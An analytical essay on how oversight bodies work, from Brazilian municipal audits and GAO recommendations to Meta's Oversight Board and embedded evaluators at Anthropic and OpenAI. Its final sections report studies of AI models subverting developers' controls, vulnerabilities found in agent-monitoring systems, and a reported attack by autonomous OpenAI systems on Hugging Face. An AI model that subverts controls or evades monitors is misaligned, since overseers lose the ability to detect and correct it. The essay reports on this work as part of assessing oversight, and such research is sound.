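Avis and colleagues used a mathematical model of mayors' incentives to estimate how much of the fall in corruption was due to voters and how much to prosecutors. They attribute 72% of the fall to mayors' fear of legal and similar consequences, 28% to their fear of voters, and less than 1% to voters replacing corrupt mayors with honest ones. Simpler comparisons also suggest that fear of voters mattered less, because the response of mayors in their second and last term, who couldn't run again, was not clearly weaker than that of first-term mayors.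 But those comparisons are imprecise, so the exact percentages depend on the model.

The government published every report, so neither study can fully separate the effect of publication from that of the audit. But in municipalities with local radio, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%, while neighbours' audits had no detectable effect where there were no local media. This suggests that mayors behaved better when they heard on the radio about audits nearby.

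More auditing seems to reduce corruption more than wider publicity does. In the model, telling every municipality about its neighbours' audits would reduce corruption by only 1% to 2%, partly because some mayors would learn that audits were rarer than they had feared. Raising the chance of an audit by ten percentage points would reduce it by 9% to 15%. Prosecutors also received the reports directly, so much of the legal threat might have remained without any publication.

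Puerto Rico offers a closer test of publication because the timing of release varied within a long-standing audit programme. Avis and colleagues cite a study by Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, which found that releasing reports just before an election, instead of after it, cut corruption by about two-thirds. The improvement had faded by later audits, possibly because mayors could predict when auditors would come.

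### How often agencies follow the advice

American agencies typically carry out more than three-quarters of GAO's recommendations, according to Global Government Forum's *GAO highlights 97 new recommendations to cut US federal government costs* (2026). GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that by March 2026, agencies and Congress had fully addressed 72% of the 2,148 proposals on duplication and waste GAO had made since 2011, and partly addressed another 5%.

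The NTSB's record is comparable. An older count by the board put its success rate at almost 82% for the more than 12,100 recommendations it had issued to all recipients since 1967, according to AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*. The FAA may be less responsive than other recipients. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 1,396 recommendations that the board had sent the agency since 2000, and found that the board had closed nearly a quarter because the FAA's action was unacceptable or because a later crash had led to a new recommendation. Some of the rest are still open, so they can't all count as successes. The board tracks each recommendation until it is closed, which usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

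Easy recommendations raise all of these rates. Suppose an overseer makes 90 minor recommendations and ten major ones, and the agency carries out 81 of the minor ones and two of the major ones. The overall rate is 83%, although the agency has ignored most of the major recommendations. If the overseer stopped making major recommendations, the rate would rise to 90%.

The State Department's record suggests that overall implementation rates can hide slower progress on major recommendations. By September 2026, the department had implemented six of the 13 recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities in April 2025, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). That is less than half, compared with the usual three-quarters, although 17 months is a short time for a difficult reform and one department may not be typical. Readers would learn much more from a published list of the major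 recommendations, with the agency's answer to each, than from any overall rate.

### Investigators and advisers

Publication separates an investigator from an adviser. Both may examine the same files and reach the same conclusion, but an adviser's report belongs to the client, who can follow it, ignore it or quote only the flattering paragraph. The client therefore controls the last step of the detection chain. Advisers can still do a lot of good, and a company may tell them things it would tell nobody else. But the company can't expect outsiders to accept private advice as proof of oversight. AT&T and Verizon expected this when they cited security assessments that they refused to release.

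Publication also lets outsiders check the overseer. A competitor, a journalist or a former employee can point out when an overseer has examined only trivial matters or accepted a weak excuse. If a body publishes nothing, its reputation will be much the same whether it is excellent or useless.

A body that can block the work, like an institutional review board, can prevent harm without telling anyone. Other bodies need to report to someone, but not always to the general public. Much of the Brazilian effect seems to have come from mayors' fear of prosecutors, and the seven-day letter goes only to Congress. At a minimum, the findings must reach someone whom the overseen organisation doesn't control and who can act on them.

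### Cautious witnesses, secrets and softened reports

An oversight body can publish its findings without publishing its interviews. This is important because witnesses may say less if they expect to read their words in a newspaper. An inspector general, for example, has a duty to protect whistleblowers' identities even in her reports to Congress. The NTSB may publish a transcript of the relevant parts of a cockpit recording but not the audio.

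How much candour publication can afford to lose depends on what the organisation would do with a private report. Let *e* be the chance of obtaining the evidence if the findings stay private, and *d* the chance that the organisation then discloses the problem itself. If the overseer always publishes what she finds, publication exposes more problems as long as her chance of obtaining the evidence stays above

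*e* × *d*

If *e* is 90% and an organisation discloses 30% of its problems, that threshold is 27%, so publication is better unless witnesses become extremely cautious. If the organisation discloses 90%, the threshold is 81%, and even a modest loss of candour makes publication worse. Secrecy therefore works best with honest organisations, but dishonest ones will also ask for it.

Some information has to stay secret. A report that described an unrepaired flaw in a telephone network, for example, would help intruders. Title 5 bars inspectors general from publishing classified material, material that another law protects, or details of a continuing criminal investigation that aren't already public. But they can't use those grounds to withhold information from Congress, except that tax records have special rules.

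The rules for major audits of government contractors are a good model for redaction. The inspector general must mark every removal from the public summary and send the full version to congressional committees within seven days. The public can then see that something is missing, and the committees can judge whether the secrecy was justified. If nobody outside the agency sees the full version, outsiders can't tell whether material was removed for security or to avoid embarrassment. Outside assessments of AI companies have the same problem.

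Finally, an overseer may soften a report to get it published. Agencies often comment on a draft, which catches mistakes but also lets them bargain over the wording. The 2022 amendments avoid this for private companies and other organisations that an inspector general names in an audit. These organisations have 30 days after publication to submit a written response, so they can't use their right of reply to delay the report. The inspector general must attach the response to the report. An organisation loses the right if it refused to provide information the inspector general had asked for, which gives organisations slightly more reason to provide it.

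Publishing the evidence along with the conclusions is a better protection than a right of reply against an overseer who softens her findings on her own, out of caution or ambition. When the NTSB opens its docket, a pilots' union or a victim's lawyer can compare the maintenance records with the board's account of them, and complain if the account is too lenient.

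## Corporate ethics councils and control by the company overseen

A corporate ethics council may publish only what the company's charter allows, whereas an inspector general must publish her recommendations even if the agency objects. The company usually also controls the council's membership, its agenda and whether it continues to exist, so it can weaken every step in detecting a problem. It can leave a risky product off the agenda, give the council no right to documents, choose members who won't recognise a technical problem, and keep the council's report confidential.

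The companies behind the five councils below gave up very different amounts of control over them.

| Council | Powers | Money | Evidence | Published | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external AI council (2019) | Advice | Unpaid members | Never settled | Nothing | Google closed it after about a week |
| DeepMind Health's independent reviewers (2016–2018) | Advice; could commission outside work | Budget from the company | Own audits and advice | Annual reports | Closed when Google absorbed the business |
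| Axon's AI ethics board (2018–2022) | Advice | Axon | What Axon brought to it | Reports | Most members resigned |
| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council (2016–2022) | Advice | Volunteers | What Twitter chose to share | No regular reports | Twitter dissolved it under a new owner |
| Meta's Oversight Board (since 2020) | Binding rulings on single posts; otherwise advice | Trust that Meta funds | Answers to questions, which Meta may decline | Rulings, advice and data on Meta's answers | Still running, with money through 2028 |

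### Four councils that ended

In March 2019, Google announced its council of eight unpaid outside advisers, who were to meet four times a year. *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022) points out that nobody had made clear which projects the council would monitor, whom it would report to or which executives would act on its advice.

The immediate cause of its collapse was a dispute over its membership. O'Brien and Lerman recount in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that one member, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. Thousands of employees then demanded the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her past remarks about transgender people and immigrants. Google shut down the whole council, saying it couldn't "function as we wanted".

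Critics thought the council would have achieved little anyway. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Irina Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change how Google developed products, and Meg Leta Jones said such boards "at best provide insight and at worst cover". Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve, rejected the charge that the council was for show, saying "I just don't think Google is that stupid." She added that companies like Google worry about liability and need to show the public that they tried their best before releasing a product. She meant this as a reason to believe Google was serious, but the same worry can produce liability cover if a company gets as much credit for appearing to try as for trying.

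DeepMind Health, the medical arm of Google's AI company DeepMind, gave its reviewers more power to investigate. They could commission their own security audits and legal advice, and they published annual reports. But they did not uncover the company's best-known problem, which journalists exposed before the panel published anything. A London hospital trust had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, and in 2017 the British data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law. The reviewers' second report, in 2018, warned of the risk that DeepMind could gain too much market power over hospitals. Later that year, Google announced that it would absorb the health business, and the panel closed.

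In 2019, Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its ethics board's advice not to put facial recognition on the cameras. In 2022, the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards, following the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Resigning was an effective protest that made public a disagreement Axon could otherwise have kept quiet, but the members could not repeat it once they had left the board.

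Twitter's council was a network of outside groups, eventually about 100, that advised on subjects such as harassment and child safety. It had no say over individual posts. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. That December, three council members resigned in public protest, and within days Twitter dissolved the council by e-mail, shortly before a scheduled meeting.

### What the end of a council proves

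A company might close an ethics council because it is ineffective, because it has become inconvenient or because its members have become an embarrassment. Google closed its council over its membership, before the council had time to make an inconvenient finding. The closure is therefore not evidence that the council would have been weak, although its design suggests that it would have been.

Inconvenience fits Axon best, although the members chose to leave. Their advice mattered until it conflicted with something the chief executive badly wanted. DeepMind Health is harder to classify. A corporate reorganisation removed the business that the panel was reviewing, which is enough to explain why the panel ended. But Google could have kept the panel for its new health division, and it may have been reluctant to do so because the panel had just raised the subject of market power. Twitter's council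 seems to have been both inconvenient and empty by the end, since its members were criticising a new owner who did not have to listen to them.

So a council's closure is weak evidence of how good it was. Surviving councils can be misleading too. Suppose that 50 councils find problems and 50 don't, and that each year companies close 20% of the first group for being a nuisance and 5% of the second to save money. After five years, about 16 of the first group and 39 of the second remain. Only about 30% of the surviving councils find problems, compared with about 75% of the closed ones. If companies mainly closed useless councils, the pattern would be reversed. Nobody has the closure rates needed to tell which pattern is closer to the truth.

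The known cases are also a biased sample because they are the ones that made the news. Some companies presumably stop consulting a council without announcing it. Other councils may talk managers out of bad products in private, and outsiders could not tell them from councils that do nothing.

### How much control Meta gave up

Meta's Oversight Board is the strongest of the five because Meta, then called Facebook, deliberately limited its own control. The board's members, about 20 outsiders, review the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up, judging each against both the company's rules and international human rights law. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor on the board, said in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that it began "out of utter crisis" and not idealism. Facebook was then under attack over privacy and its role in violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

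Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust in Delaware. It first put in $130 million and later pledged another $150 million. According to the board, Meta can't take the money back, and the trust can spend it only on the board. The trust also has the formal power to appoint and remove members (Facebook, *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*, 2019), so Meta can't dismiss a member over an unwelcome ruling.

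The board was less independent of Facebook at first. The company chose the first co-chairs and then selected the other first members jointly with them, according to Facebook (2019). It also selected the individual trustees, according to Lawfare. The board has since taken the lead in choosing its own members, so Facebook's influence over membership should fade.

Meta gave up less control over the agenda. Users can appeal to its Oversight Board, and the members choose which cases to take, but the company's lawyers can exclude cases they consider ineligible under the bylaws. In its first transparency report, from October 2021, the board counted about 524,000 user appeals between October 2020 and June 2021. By the end of that period, it had decided 11 cases and overturned Facebook's decision in eight.

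Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the board since its creation, told Yoshino that the common complaint about how few cases the board takes is misguided, because many appeals concern simple mistakes that the company is happy to correct. The board's figures partly support her. Shortlisting alone led Facebook to concede that it had been wrong in 38 cases, nearly five times as many as the board overturned. But this doesn't help the hundreds of thousands of users whose appeals never reached a shortlist.

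The rulings on single posts bind Meta because Meta has promised to obey them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law review article, objects that they "technically bind no one" and that the board "exists at the whim of its creator". This looks legally right, since no statute backs the board. But according to Yoshino, Meta has obeyed all of the more than 200 rulings so far. He said he was "incredibly proud" of both the board and Meta over a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, appeared to threaten his opponents. The board's members feared that Hun Sen would ban Facebook if the video was removed, but Meta took it down anyway.

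Meta must respond publicly to the board's wider recommendations but may reject them. Yoshino thinks the recommendations have had more effect than the rulings, because many of the rulings concerned obvious moderation mistakes, while the recommendations addressed their causes. In one case, moderators missed a post in which a call for transgender people to kill themselves was disguised as a joke about curtains. Removing the post corrected that mistake, but the board also asked whether Meta was training moderators to spot such disguises.

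By the board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. That figure combines easy and hard recommendations, and "in part" may cover very different degrees of adoption. Some of the changes are substantial, though. In *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the co-chairs credit the board with Meta's protocol for wars and other crises, and with notices that tell users which rule they broke.

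The board has also uncovered at least one failure that the company didn't know about. According to the Oversight Board, in a case about Facebook's rules on dangerous individuals, the company discovered that it had lost track of an exception to those rules for three years. The exception clearly allowed the post that Facebook had removed. Without the case, the company might have gone on wrongly deleting such posts.

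### What Facebook left out about prominent users

The board did much worse with a larger problem. Facebook had a system called cross-check, which gave certain prominent users' posts an extra review before the company removed them. In early 2021, Facebook asked the board to rule on its suspension of Donald Trump, and specifically asked how to treat political leaders' accounts. It did not mention cross-check in the referral or the first case files. The board had to ask whether Trump's page had gone through ordinary moderation before it learned that cross-check applied to him.

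In its May 2021 ruling, the board recommended that Facebook explain how it chose accounts for cross-check and publish the system's error rates compared with those of ordinary enforcement. Facebook claimed to be "implementing fully" the first recommendation, but its published explanation did not meaningfully describe the criteria. Facebook refused the second, saying that cross-check affected only a "small number of decisions" and that it had no way to make the comparison.

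In September, The Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. A 2019 internal review had found that moderators never looked at up to 90% of the reported posts. Facebook told the board that this figure came from an analysis of anecdotal cases, and that moderators now reviewed 84% of such posts. It conceded that it should not have used the phrase "small number", but argued that cross-check reviews, which averaged under 10,000 a day, were few compared with the millions of moderation decisions it made daily.

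The board then published its verdict that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming", and called the omission from the Trump referral unacceptable. It also disclosed that Facebook had fully answered 130 of its 156 questions about individual cases, partly answered 12 and declined 14. That 83% answer rate can't measure what the company leaves out. The board admitted that it had never directly asked how large cross-check was, because it hadn't known that the question was important.

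After the newspaper's report, Facebook agreed to share the leaked documents with the Oversight Board and asked it to review cross-check. In December 2022, the board concluded that the system seemed "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" than to protect human rights, which Meta had claimed was its purpose. Even after Meta had identified listed users' posts as breaking the rules, they could stay up for days awaiting a second review, the period when they were likely to spread fastest. The board made at least 32 recommendations about the system.

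The board therefore recognised and reported the problem once it had the evidence, but journalists had to obtain that evidence first. It deserves credit for publicly accusing the company that funds it of withholding information, which a council set up as liability cover would have been unlikely to do. Yet without the leak, Facebook could have cited its answers to the board as proof that somebody had examined cross-check.

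### New rules made without the board

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hate speech, including those protecting immigrants and LGBT people. He had not consulted Meta's Oversight Board, and one of its co-chairs said the changes came as a surprise. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 campaign groups, fact-checkers and other organisations asked the members to resign together, calling it a board "that has no real power".

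The members stayed and reviewed the new rules through individual cases. The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* reported that in April they criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". They objected again in September 2026, when Meta was testing user-written notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checking. The board warned that the notes were not enough on their own and urged Meta to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

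A mass resignation from Meta's Oversight Board would have drawn attention, as it did at Axon, but it would also have ended the only outside review of Meta's moderation with access to the company. The campaigners were right that the board's binding power covers only single posts, and that Meta can rewrite the rules for billions of posts without asking it. The board can still test the new rules against human rights law, but its conclusions are only advice.

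### Money and permission in 2026

The trust protects the money Meta has already paid, but Meta can still decide not to provide more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that the company had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly for the year and signalled further cuts. Staff were expecting layoffs, and Meta was sending the board fewer cases and policy questions.

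In May, Meta promised an extra $13 million to keep the board running through 2028, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, which cites Reuters. In 2024 the company had promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). Announcing the new money, co-chair Paolo Carozza praised "Meta's leadership" in supporting independent scrutiny. Even if the praise was sincere, overseers shouldn't have to thank the organisation they oversee for their budget.

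Platformer's sources blamed the cuts on changing priorities and the cost of Meta's AI data centres. That explanation is at least as plausible as punishment for the board's criticism in 2025, since Meta was also replacing human moderators with automated systems. In either case, a smaller staff will look into fewer problems.

The obvious solution is to find other clients, and the board wants to work for AI companies. But this requires changes to its legal documents that Meta must approve, and by April Meta had not done so, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Meta has a legitimate concern, because board members have had confidential briefings on its systems and might now advise its competitors. Even so, the company that the board oversees decides whether the board may become less dependent on it.

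The Oversight Board doesn't need Meta's permission to publish opinions about other companies. In July 2026 it reported that leading AI models might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). In October it followed with an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Such work relies on what outsiders can see.

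Other social media companies had already turned the board down. Yoshino recalls "one door slammed in our face after another". Competitors thought Meta controlled the board, worried about confidentiality, and could read its published opinions for free. Companies that had considered similar boards told Klonick that their reputations weren't bad enough to need one. Publishing a voluntary council's opinions makes it more useful to everybody, but also lets other companies benefit without paying or being overseen. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors were paid from a common pool and factories couldn't refuse the one they were assigned, but a voluntary council can't impose either rule.

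### The members' defence and their advice to AI companies

Before he joined, Yoshino kept asking whether the board's decisions would be binding, because he didn't want to be "some kind of heat shield for Meta". He now says he has seen no evidence that the board shields the company or has slowed regulation, such as the European Union's Digital Services Act. He asks critics to compare the board with the realistic alternative. The board has only a "keyhole" into Meta, but he thinks that is far more than any other outsider has.

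His comparison is fair, and the board has a better record than the other councils here. The evidence on regulation is weaker than he suggests, because nobody can observe which laws legislators would have passed without the board. The European law shows only that the board didn't stop one determined regulator. Still, the board has spent years publishing Meta's failures, which counts against calling it liability cover.

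Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, turn this experience into advice. They want AI companies to set up independent bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. At a minimum, these bodies should have:

- funding that the company can't revoke
- members from around the world, with fixed, staggered terms, whom nobody can remove except for cause
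- a defined remit that can adapt as the company changes, and a duty to act
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

Yoshino and Lemos also want overseers to apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience. Of their two examples, human rights law meets that test, but Meta's own community standards do not, as Meta showed by changing them in January 2025. Both have a stake in this advice, since AI companies that take it might hire their board, but they are candid about the board's faults. Yoshino says that if the board were starting today, Meta would not be its only funder.

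They apply the same tests to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority on the AI company's board. This majority gives the trust power over the business that no ethics council has. But in July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos objected that the trust's governing agreement was not public, that trustees served only one-year terms, and that shareholders kept poorly understood powers to override the trust.

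Their minimum list leaves out a right to the company's records. In 2021 the Oversight Board already had irrevocable funding, members Facebook couldn't dismiss and a public answer to every recommendation, but it still learned the size of Facebook's cross-check program from a newspaper. An AI company could adopt everything on the list and still choose which test results its overseers see.

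## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

A company can less easily withhold information from someone who works inside it than from someone who attends four meetings a year. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies endorsed embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic and OpenAI have since signed agreements with the first such evaluators, on quite different terms.

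Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They were to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise after autonomous systems built by his company attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Microsoft's chief executive also supported the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

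Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). As Anthropic describes it, the accord commits companies to less than Amodei and Altman promised, because a company could fulfil it by working with an evaluator who sees very little. OpenAI presents its programme as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but says the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

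### What Anthropic agreed to

The widest access went to METR, a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the six METR evaluators see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment team sees, except for customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and might leak something by accident, and because a model's design rarely matters for judging its risks. Managers can approve an exception when it does matter. METR must also keep the six apart from its other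 staff.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, it decides what they see, and they need its approval to publish. In the other two, it can't veto publication, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it has the final say on what falls into those categories. The evaluator may state publicly what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which has the widest access.

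SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, has had less freedom. It spent two months reviewing the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic gave it the unredacted text, 110 extra pages and answers to more than 70 questions, but could have vetoed or redacted its review. SecureBio is now reviewing the August report, and Anthropic may give it wider access afterwards.

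The third evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. Accenture has many other clients, so it may not depend on Anthropic financially, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic says it would prefer a pooled or government fund, similar to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, but no such fund exists yet.

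METR relies much less on Anthropic's money. It evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, according to METR (2026). It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Anthropic is discussing with METR and other nonprofits whether the nonprofits could pay for some of the embedded work themselves.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced four "embedded assessors" on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task.

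Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting the company's controls, whether models do this in tests or in internal use, and whether people could detect it from a model's reasoning. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unflattering.

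Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms unusually fully:

- OpenAI pays nothing for the work but covers computing, devices and desks.
- OpenAI must approve each member of staff, and may screen them for security risks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
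- Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging restriction, because a company's most capable models are often the ones it has not released. Transluce will see at least one unreleased model. If it finds a serious problem in it, it can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the unredacted report, but not the public. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

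METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for bad behaviour that the company's tests missed. It will choose its own priorities within the access OpenAI allows. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is closer to a contractor. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of independence, but an evaluator that the company might one day buy is still in an awkward position.

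### What evaluators have found so far

Most findings so far come from work that began before the new terms. In two three-week exercises, in March and October 2026, outside testers found new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, according to METR. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version.

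Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR. ("Misalignment" means that an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend.) They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and had little to do with safeguards or training. They doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After reading the report's private version, which also described past incidents and how the monitoring had responded, they considered the monitoring weaker than the public version suggested and urged Anthropic to publish four of the omitted facts.

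METR's biggest investigation looked at how much AI is speeding up AI research. If models help to build their successors, a company's models could improve faster than its precautions. Between August 12 and October 29, METR interviewed researchers and examined test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

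Most of the METR team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On an index combining many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI.

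Access to unreleased models seems to have made a difference here. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace of progress hasn't changed, but that the internal models' scores make this hard to maintain. He adds that METR's own team had not expected a large speed-up.

METR also exposed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic considered its estimate more likely too high than too low, but readers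 could not tell how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and did not concede that current ones had met the threshold. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose this, so the disclosure can't be credited to METR alone. Still, Anthropic moved towards METR's position after an adverse finding, which organisations don't usually do when they use an evaluator as liability cover.

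### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI faster. METR could still disclose the redactions and say which of its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. It admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", Brinsa reports.

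Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. This is a better argument for secrecy than most companies have, because if rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing ways to speed it up would undermine safety. Anthropic also says that malicious people could use some safety information. Evaluators have security problems too. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its computer systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

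But the argument is convenient for Anthropic too, and outsiders can't check whether it justifies each redaction. Redactions are also worrying because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can keep a client's invoices private because other accountants know what a proper audit involves. AI evaluators have no such standard, so their verdicts are worth less if other experts can't see the evidence.

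The formal rules also did not predict how much Anthropic removed. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under terms that let the company veto their review or cut any part of it, yet it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. From the assessment of AI acceleration, it removed most of the best evidence, probably because a method for speeding up research is worth a great deal to a competitor. This assessment also began before the October announcement, and Anthropic's right to redact covered *any* non-public information. The narrower rule, with categories agreed in advance, has therefore probably not been seriously tested.

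One solution would be to give the full report to someone outside the company who can keep it confidential. American inspectors general already send Congress the full versions of major contract audits. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which will receive Transluce's unredacted report, is a weaker substitute because it belongs to the organisation being overseen, although it is independent of the managers.

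### Talking to employees

Embedded evaluators should be good at collecting tips because they share an office with the people who know where the problems are. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

OpenAI's rules make this difficult. It has pre-approved certain employees to talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so an employee who thinks her manager is hiding a failed safety test would have to reveal herself to the company first. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Requiring confirmation is reasonable in that employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence. But although Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm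 something, OpenAI still decides which inconvenient remarks to confirm.

According to Von Arx, none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Von Arx's and Ahmad's accounts can both be true, because an evaluator may see a great deal of data without knowing which part of it an employee would have told her to look at.

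Anthropic has encouraged its staff to speak to METR as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. This makes it much easier for METR to collect tips, but it does not protect an employee whose manager objects to what she said.

### Who can send the evaluators away

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei gave as the model, work for a government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them.

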